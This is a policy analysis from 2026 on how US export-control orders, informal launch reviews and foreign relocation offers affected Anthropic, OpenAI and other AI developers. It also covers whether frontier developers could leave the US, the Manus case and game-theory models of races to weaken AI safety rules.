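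Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours before launch, and it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases by frontier developers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company had tested could write the same exploit code.

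Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government published no technical case to compare with Anthropic's account. Officials also had a reason to act before they knew how far the bypass reached, because Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. But if other companies' models could do the same, those companies could not tell why only Anthropic had received an order.

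The end of the dispute was hardly more informative. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear which changes had met the department's concerns, especially about foreign users, who regained access along with everyone else. Another developer could learn from the case that a jailbreak report might lead to its model being taken off the market, but not how serious the jailbreak would have to be.

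### OpenAI's managed launch

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launch. It thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reports that two White House offices had pushed for a phased release and that Lutnick called chief executive Sam Altman even after OpenAI had shared its plans.

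Officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI replied that the strongest version was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that restricting access kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. It complied with the request because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, which it was preparing by July.

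OpenAI called its limits voluntary, but it had good reason to agree to whatever officials asked, because the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal, while Anthropic could take the Pentagon's designation to court.

### Worse than the rules they had opposed?

Much of the AI industry had backed Trump, hoping to escape the Biden administration's safety policies. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June, executives at frontier companies considered the new approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The claim comes from a Politico article that PYMNTS also summarises in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS agrees that some in the industry missed Biden-style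 regulation, but attributes the "far more damaging" comparison to Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser. The comparison is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, because Khan had an obvious reason to prefer the old policy and the executives were unnamed.

A trade group and two developers publicly called for formal rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, saw a "real need for a formal process" in place of one-off licences. OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic wanted rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It had said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

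The government's actions were both strict and unpredictable, and a company that loses its best product for over two weeks will complain however clear the rule is. The two developers' requests help show which problem concerned them more. Both objected to not knowing how reviews would work, but neither asked the government to stop reviewing models before release. They may have been tactful, since asking for a better process is more diplomatic than asking officials to leave them alone.

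Companies may have been less happy than they said in public. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to frontier developers compared the situation to "walking on eggshells". A government that acts without criteria can therefore receive fewer complaints than one with a strict published rule, because companies fear what it will do next.

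Anthropic also tried to supply some of the missing criteria itself. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

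The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on this scale's first question if weaker models could do the same work. The government did not have to adopt the scale, but it would give both sides a common way to argue about the next case. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, help from its technical staff in testing them, and computing power.

Smaller companies had less reason to want formal rules. At a San Francisco technology conference in October, founders and venture capitalists were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Most start-ups don't train models that could prompt an export-control order, so they got the light regulation they wanted while OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty.

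Gioino (2026) reports that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks by early August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the framework was still unpublished and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Any developer that had seen it would have a clearer idea of what officials wanted than a new competitor that had not. By then, leading developers had also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, so they had more guidance than in June but still no law.

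### Offers from Europe

European politicians saw an opportunity almost immediately. In March Matthias Mieves, a digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, proposed bringing Anthropic to Berlin, Paris or Munich. He suggested that pension funds and other European investors could finance the move and that governments could guarantee to work with the company. Daniel Abbou, head of a German AI industry association, liked the idea but called it unrealistic in DW's *Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026). Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors, and the company depended on American cloud services and capital markets. Abbou thought a joint research laboratory in Europe would be more practical.

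Officials in Britain's technology department worked on proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and list its shares in both London and the United States. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, citing the Financial Times, says they stepped up their efforts because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The export-control directive prompted a more ambitious offer from Austria. In a letter released on 28 June, state secretary Alexander Pröll asked the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU, offering "legal certainty, market access, capital" and values that would suit the company. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reports that he didn't say how this would be done. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026)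 notes that he could have meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or an agreement about where data is stored.

Pröll put legal certainty first, but Austria could not provide much of it because the EU was about to postpone part of its own AI Act. Anthropic already had access to the European market, and it was not short of capital, since private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Europe could still offer distance from the US government, but that would have helped only if the company could take its models with it, which Washington might have prevented.

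### What Anthropic did

Anthropic took a much larger London office in April, but its dispute with the Pentagon may have had little to do with it. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, committed to expanding in London in February, before the designation.

Anthropic listed its shares on the American Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut ever, but the dual listing in London did not happen. Investors in Britain could still buy shares through a platform called RetailBook, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*.

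Anthropic did not immediately comment on Austria's letter, and it does not appear to have since announced any plan to move its headquarters, legal seat or main research teams. Instead it worked with the US government on a lasting framework, as Greenberg told the European Parliament in July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that Anthropic had a commercial motive for resolving the dispute, since open hostility with the administration could have spoiled the share sale.

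The uncertainty did not scare off investors. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). In March, around the time of the designation, it had been worth $380 billion. The company might have been worth even more without the government's actions, but demand for AI grew so much in between that we can't tell from the share price how much they cost it.

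### Why nobody left

Moving abroad would not have solved all of Anthropic's problems. The Pentagon's designation was a customer's decision about a supplier, and the Pentagon could just as easily refuse to buy Claude from a company in Berlin. The export-control directive was a stronger reason to leave, because it depended on the developer and its technology being American. This made it similar to a location-based rule, which the EU AI Act is not.

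Pindyck's theory of investment suggests another reason to stay. Leaving a country is expensive and hard to reverse, so a company unsure about future rules may delay leaving, just as it would delay building a data centre. Suppose leaving costs 20. It saves 50 if case-by-case control lasts and nothing if the government soon adopts clear rules, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Leaving now gains the company 5 on average. If it waits to find out and leaves only if control lasts, it saves 40 instead of 50, but its average gain rises to 10 because it avoids paying to leave when clear rules are adopted.

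- Leave now: 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5
- Wait: 0.5 × (50 − 10 − 20) = 10

The company waits, even though leaving now looks worthwhile. If it became 90% sure that case-by-case control would last, leaving now would be worth 25 and waiting only 18, so it would leave. A real frontier developer would face far higher moving costs, but the same reasoning applies. In the summer of 2026, developers had reason to expect clearer rules within months, because the June order required the administration to set up its testing process by August.

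Customers can switch suppliers more easily than developers can relocate. Senate Democrats claimed in August that the administration's lack of clarity was pushing American companies towards Chinese models, Gioino reports. The senators were attacking a political opponent, and price alone could explain the change, since the Chinese models were cheaper. But a business that lost access to Fable 5 without warning on a Friday evening had good reason to keep a second supplier.

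Anthropic's foreign researchers also had reason to worry, since the directive barred them from models that some of them had presumably helped to build. If the government repeated such orders, Anthropic might do more of its hiring in London without moving its headquarters. A single 18-day order is too little evidence to show whether that would happen.

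## Could a frontier developer leave its home country?

Anthropic stayed in the United States in 2026 despite offers from Europe, but it might not have been free to accept them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing powers to stop a frontier developer from leaving, and probably would.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts a company as having left only if it is out of the US government's reach. A developer that moved its headquarters to Toronto but kept renting American servers would not count, because the US government could order the servers' owners to cut it off.

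### What would have to move

A developer would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property abroad to get out of its home government's reach. Its most valuable intellectual property is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The government could use the Export Administration Regulations to stop a developer from moving its chips abroad. Shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the same company still owns it on arrival, and the president can change what is controlled without asking Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve a foreign bank, landlord or government, so the president could use this law to stop even a company that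 left all its chips behind. Breaking either law can lead to prison.

The law on model weights is less settled. Redwood Research says that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that a Biden-era rule put the unpublished weights of some advanced models under export control if they were trained on US-controlled hardware. The Trump administration rescinded that rule. The emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped Trump from banning TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption covers weights too. But the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 three days after its launch, so the government could probably fill a gap in the rules quickly.

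Courts might overturn an order against a departing company. They have ruled against Trump's tariffs, although Redwood Research thinks that ruling matters little here because a tariff is a tax, not a ban. A judge can also suspend an order during the case. Even so, a company with frozen bank accounts would be in trouble within weeks.

Leaving in secret would be close to impossible. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know the plan, and the chips are in a small number of very large buildings. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025. That total, built up over several years, is about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a single data centre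 in Tennessee.

A desperate company could abandon its chips and start again abroad. Redwood Research expects that it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. The company would also lose access to American investors and to every foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States, including nearly all the large ones, and might struggle even to pay salaries.

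This assumes that a president would want to use these powers. Redwood Research predicts that officials, Congress and the public would support blocking a move, and compares the likely shock to that of Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. A government that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the company's models would probably try to stop the whole company from leaving.

### Where the compute is

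Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which strengthens the argument. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which listed individual machines, found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had about 15%.

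The largest sites in November 2026, ranked by the power available for computing, were as follows, according to Epoch AI:

| Data centre | Location | Power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 MW |
| Nusajaya (DayOne) | Johor, Malaysia | 473 MW |

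The Malaysian site drops out of the top five when sites are ranked by computing capacity instead of power. The concentration in the United States will probably last, since the five sites with the largest planned capacity are also American and should be finished in 2027 or 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking leaves out planned sites until construction starts, so it could miss big foreign projects.

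Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A developer that rents chips could move abroad without shipping any hardware, by letting a contract in Texas expire and signing one in Norway. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If Microsoft owned the Norwegian data centre, an American order could still cut off the developer's access.

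The US can also control the use of chips that foreign companies own. In November 2026 it restricted China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the restriction could end South-East Asia's data centre boom. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. American rules could slow a developer that moved from San Francisco to Berlin just as they could slow Moonshot in Beijing.

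### What could get out anyway

The United States already lets a lot of AI hardware go abroad. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). If he allows those sales, he might not object to an American company moving some of its chips to London.

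Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn profits for American companies and make other countries depend on them, while a developer's departure would do neither. It adds that Washington can later stop chip sales but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This last point is the most persuasive, since the government was restricting Chinese access to chips again within a year of the H200 decision.

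The Gulf states are building data centres on a scale that could support a frontier developer. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be more than twice the size of any American site in Epoch AI's ranking. The project depends on an agreement between the two governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirates got permission to buy advanced chips in bulk only in July 2026, after years of requests and after helping the United States in a military campaign, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. By September the Emirates were revising the plans because of the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian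 attacks, sources say* (2026). A developer that moved there would still need American permission for its chips and would also face the risk of war.

Developers can get money from the Gulf more easily than they can get chips there. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A developer cut off from American investors might therefore find others in the Gulf, although a fund with large American holdings would hesitate to back a company that the US government had sanctioned.

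Staff are the hardest asset for a government to hold, because they can resign one at a time. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are returning to China. Redwood Research accepts that individuals can leave, but doubts that they could compete using what they remember, without the weights, chips and money they left behind. Mistral, whose three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, is a partial test of this. It has built a substantial business but has not caught up with the leading American developers.

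A slow shift would be harder to block than a sudden one, because no single step looks like a departure. Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of compute, 90 of them at home. It doubles its total every year and puts 40% of the new capacity abroad:

| | At home | Abroad | Share at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After 1 year | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| After 2 years | 270 | 130 | 68% |
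| After 3 years | 510 | 290 | 64% |

After three years, the developer has almost three times as much compute abroad as it originally had worldwide. It has never moved a chip abroad or reduced its compute at home, so officials would have had little to object to. Redwood Research nevertheless expects a backlash even against gradual moves, and cites a rescinded Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. The developer here would have met that requirement every year. But all 290 units of its foreign compute would have needed chips that Washington can control, so it would have gained bargaining power while still depending on the US government.

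Redwood Research's argument is convincing when applied to a complete exit that the president opposes, but much weaker when applied to partial moves, such as hiring hundreds of researchers in London. A partial move may be all a company wants.

### Threats to leave

Redwood Research concludes that developers can't gain leverage by threatening to relocate. That follows for negotiations with the US federal government, but not for those with the EU or California, the targets of developers' best-known threats. The federal government would not stop OpenAI from withdrawing its service from Europe or moving to Texas.

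In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He worried that a draft would class the company's general-purpose models as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge, answered that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Within days Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September it announced its first office in the EU, in Dublin. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. OpenAI had been lobbying privately for roughly that since 2022, so the public threat may have made no difference.

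California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The company reportedly paused talks about more office space in San Francisco. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that Kwon's argument made no sense, because the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, and no frontier developer left the state over either bill.

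A later possible threat concerned company law. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring proceed in return for several commitments, including one to stay in California. Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

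No company left in any of these cases, but each got much of what it wanted. The threats could have helped without being credible, because a politician who already dislikes a bill can point to them. They could also have made no difference, since Newsom heard objections to SB 1047 from investors, academics and members of Congress as well as from OpenAI.

Technology companies sometimes carry out threats to withdraw a product. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law, but kept the rest of its Canadian business. A government should take a threat to withhold a model more seriously than a threat to relocate.

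### What happened when Manus moved

Few AI companies have moved to another country. Palantir only moved from one American state to another, but HeyGen, which makes AI video avatars, started in Shenzhen and moved to Los Angeles. The most revealing case is Manus, a start-up whose AI agent can write code and do market research.

Manus runs its agent on Western models and does not train its own, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). In July 2025 it closed its Chinese offices, moved its operations to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent company there. The move let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. In December Meta bought it for about $2 billion and said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

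On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's $2 billion deal for Manus complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March officials summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. They questioned the men, then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said it knew nothing about a ban. On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the investment in a one-line statement and told the parties to undo the deal.

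By then Meta had absorbed part of Manus. Quartz (2026) reported that former Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore office while their founders were stuck in China. In June the original investors, including Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September Manus was independent again under its founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

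China does not appear to have intervened publicly in the five months between the move and the sale. It acted after an American rival bought the company, which suggests it cared more about losing control of the technology than about losing the office. Moving the legal seat did not protect Manus, because the founders answered a summons to Beijing. Meta insisted that the purchase was legal, but it had good reason not to defy the order because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

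Beijing has since made it harder for other companies to follow Manus abroad. Regulations in force since 1 July 2026 let officials supervise an overseas investment from start to finish and explicitly tie such investments to national security. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that some observers welcomed the added clarity. But Liu Tingting, a lawyer who advises Chinese companies going abroad, said it was still unclear what the rules allowed, and expected investment in sensitive sectors to slow for a while. Another adviser said companies were waiting to see how officials would apply the rules. China is also pushing companies to unwind structures in which an offshore parent owns a Chinese business, according to *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026). State policy in China therefore now affects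 even where a company is legally based, whereas an American company can move its legal seat from Delaware to Texas with a shareholder vote.

### Which AI companies resemble crypto firms?

Kraken could easily move its headquarters to Wyoming because it had little to move besides software and a largely remote staff. Manus was in a similar position, as are most companies that build products on other developers' models, and small developers that rent a few hundred chips for a month at a time. Developers that publish their weights don't need to move them, since anyone in any country can download the model. The rescinded American rule on weights did not apply to published ones.

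The bitcoin miners who left China did so after the government banned their business. A frontier developer's data centres have something in common with bitcoin mines, but the developer would have to move its chips out of a country whose government wanted to keep them.

A company also becomes harder to move as it becomes more valuable. China let Manus leave when it was a promising start-up but intervened when Meta paid $2 billion for it. Founders are freest to choose their jurisdiction before they have trained a large model or built anything else a government would want to keep.

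## Does competition for developers make the AI race less safe?

Two kinds of competition could make AI less safe. Developers may skimp on safety to release a powerful model before their rivals, which could happen within a single country even if no developer could relocate. Governments may also weaken their rules to attract or keep developers. This becomes a race to the bottom if every government ends up with weaker rules than it would prefer them all to have. The two kinds of competition can reinforce each other, because a government that drops a rule to keep a developer can no longer use that rule to stop the developer from cutting corners.

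### Why developers might cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

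A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

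s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2, full enmity and five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The formulas for this and two other cases give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
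| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is also more likely when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will take more risks to stay ahead. Extra teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

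### When does a race need regulation?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Teams that skip safety work move faster and save money, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is working best.

Suppose that the first team to finish wins 100, unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, and an unsafe team has a 60% chance of a setback. Counting only the final prize, and adjusting for how much sooner a fast team collects it, a team can expect:

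| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 1.5 × 50 = 30 |

Each team does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 30 when they could have had 50 if both were safe. Han and colleagues call the range of setback risks where this happens the dilemma zone, and at this speed it runs from 33% to 78%. Above 78%, teams choose safety without a rule requiring it. Below 33%, both earn more by racing, so a safety rule would reduce their welfare.

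These boundaries apply when a large prize is close. When the prize is far off, teams care more about their regular earnings and can be too cautious. Lighter monitoring would then make them better off. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and regulation is useful in more situations.

"Welfare" here means the teams' average payoff. The researchers also tested a version in which the harm from a setback is spread among the teams, but they did not count harm to people outside the race. A risk far below 33% could justify a safety rule if an AI accident could kill members of the public.

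Both models also assume that coming first is worth a great deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that this may not be true of AI. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and often face more settled rules. The race may also have no end, so that companies must keep working to stay ahead. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI races, also criticises that research for focusing on winner-takes-all races.

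### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a similar game in pairs. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

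The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Participants responded more to each other, and the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high right after the rival made one, other things equal. People who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

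Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their results suggest this, but their experiment never varied how competitive the race was, and they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Repeating the experiment with AI players would not resolve the question, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to frontier language models and found that the models played more extreme strategies than people.

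There is little direct evidence about real developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which found that competition over ChatGPT had pushed companies to compromise their own safety standards. The models plausibly explain such behaviour, but they can't measure how much safety work companies have skipped.

### When governments undercut each other

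If developers face this kind of dilemma, a government could resolve it by requiring all of them to be safe. Whether a government will do so depends partly on what it expects to lose.

Suppose two governments each host AI activity worth 10. Each government that adopts strict rules adds safety worth 2 to each country, because a safer model benefits people everywhere. If only one government is strict, the lax one takes a share m of the strict one's activity.

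| | m = 0.1 | m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 14 each | 14 each |
| One strict, one lax | Strict 11, lax 13 | Strict 8, lax 16 |
| Both lax | 10 each | 10 each |

If both governments are strict, each gets 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. A government that relaxes while its rival stays strict gets 12 + 10m, which is more than 14 only if m is above 0.2. The threshold is the same when the rival is lax, because staying strict then yields 12 − 10m and relaxing yields 10. So if less than a fifth of the activity would move, each government does better by being strict, whatever the other does. If more than a fifth would move, both relax and get 10, although both would get 14 if they stayed strict.

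The threshold is the safety benefit of 2 divided by the activity of 10, or 20%. If strict rules added only 0.5 in safety, undercutting would be worthwhile once 5% of the activity could move. A rule that adds little safety is therefore hard to sustain even when few companies would leave over it.

Mistaken beliefs about mobility can do as much damage as mobility itself. Suppose only 10% of activity would move, but both governments believe 40% would. Both relax their rules and lose 4. Since neither country then has lighter rules than the other, no company moves, and neither government learns that it was wrong.

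Companies have a reason to encourage such beliefs. Abiri quotes Anthropic's warning to the White House in March 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the country did not meet their energy needs. OpenAI told the British government a few weeks later that investment in AI infrastructure would flow to places whose rules encouraged AI development. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British technology group, 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

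The evidence on crypto firms, offices and relocation suggests that m is low for frontier developers' headquarters and existing research teams. It is higher for new data centres. Market-based rules give a rival government even less to gain. If Meta withholds a model from Europe, Europeans lose access to it, but no other country gains a laboratory.

### When companies respond strategically

Real governments can do more than choose between strict and lax rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a sequence in which a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its reach. Companies can respond to tougher enforcement by leaving the market.

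In their account, competition between countries can lead to four outcomes:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
- Countries agree on common rules.
- Companies apply one large market's rules everywhere.
- Rules diverge so far that companies need a separate product for each market.

They describe President Trump's January 2025 order rescinding Biden-era AI safety measures as an invitation to regulatory arbitrage. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where it brings clear economic benefits. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, explains that allowing differences between countries invites arbitrage, while closing the gaps by insisting on national control makes companies build for many separate markets. Groups of countries with similar interests may try to avoid both problems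 by agreeing on shared rules.

They worry most that governments will converge on the weak rules that companies want. A company can bring this about without leaving, by persuading regulators to share its view of the national interest. This usefully corrects the two-government example, in which only relocation puts pressure on rules. One of their examples of such capture is doubtful. They write that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, but by 2023 the same regulator accounted for most of the fines under that law.

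### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

A government might also weaken its rules so that its own developers can work faster. American politicians often justify light regulation this way. According to Abiri, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. OpenAI has warned that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Evidence that developers rarely relocate does not refute this argument, because a country could fall behind China without losing any developers to it.

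Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument for giving up regulation to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to Abiri, it assumes that moving fast produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that being first with few safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and predicts "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other and both become less secure.

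Abiri challenges the first assumption with a public ranking based on users' votes. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in that ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time. But the figures are now almost two years old, and such a ranking leaves out unreleased models. The gap also narrowed from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, a standard knowledge test. Part of that narrowing may have happened only because the test had become too easy, since scores bunch together as models approach full marks.

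A short lead can also be used to argue for either side. If China can catch up in six months, Abiri can argue that such a brief advantage isn't worth a permanent risk. Supporters of speed can reply that a rule causing a six-month delay would erase the entire lead, and that even a brief lead might be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. The disagreement is then about how long a particular rule would delay developers. A 30-day government review, the maximum in President Trump's June 2026 order, would use up a sixth of a six-month lead if developers could do nothing useful in the meantime. Publishing a risk framework should take far less time.

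Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows developers is mixed. Abiri relies partly on the British fintech sandbox, but its benefits, if there were any, went to little-known start-ups. Abiri also cites China, which has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Those rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers work without restrictions, but also shows that a rule can delay a developer considerably.

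The third assumption is the hardest to test. Sam Altman has argued that AI should develop with democratic values, and some researchers think they need access to the most advanced models to learn how to make such models safe. Supporters of faster development see both as reasons for democracies to build advanced AI first. Abiri replies that rivals can steal or copy a model, so the first country to build a dangerous system may soon lose control of it. Required testing before release could also give safety researchers better access than they have now.

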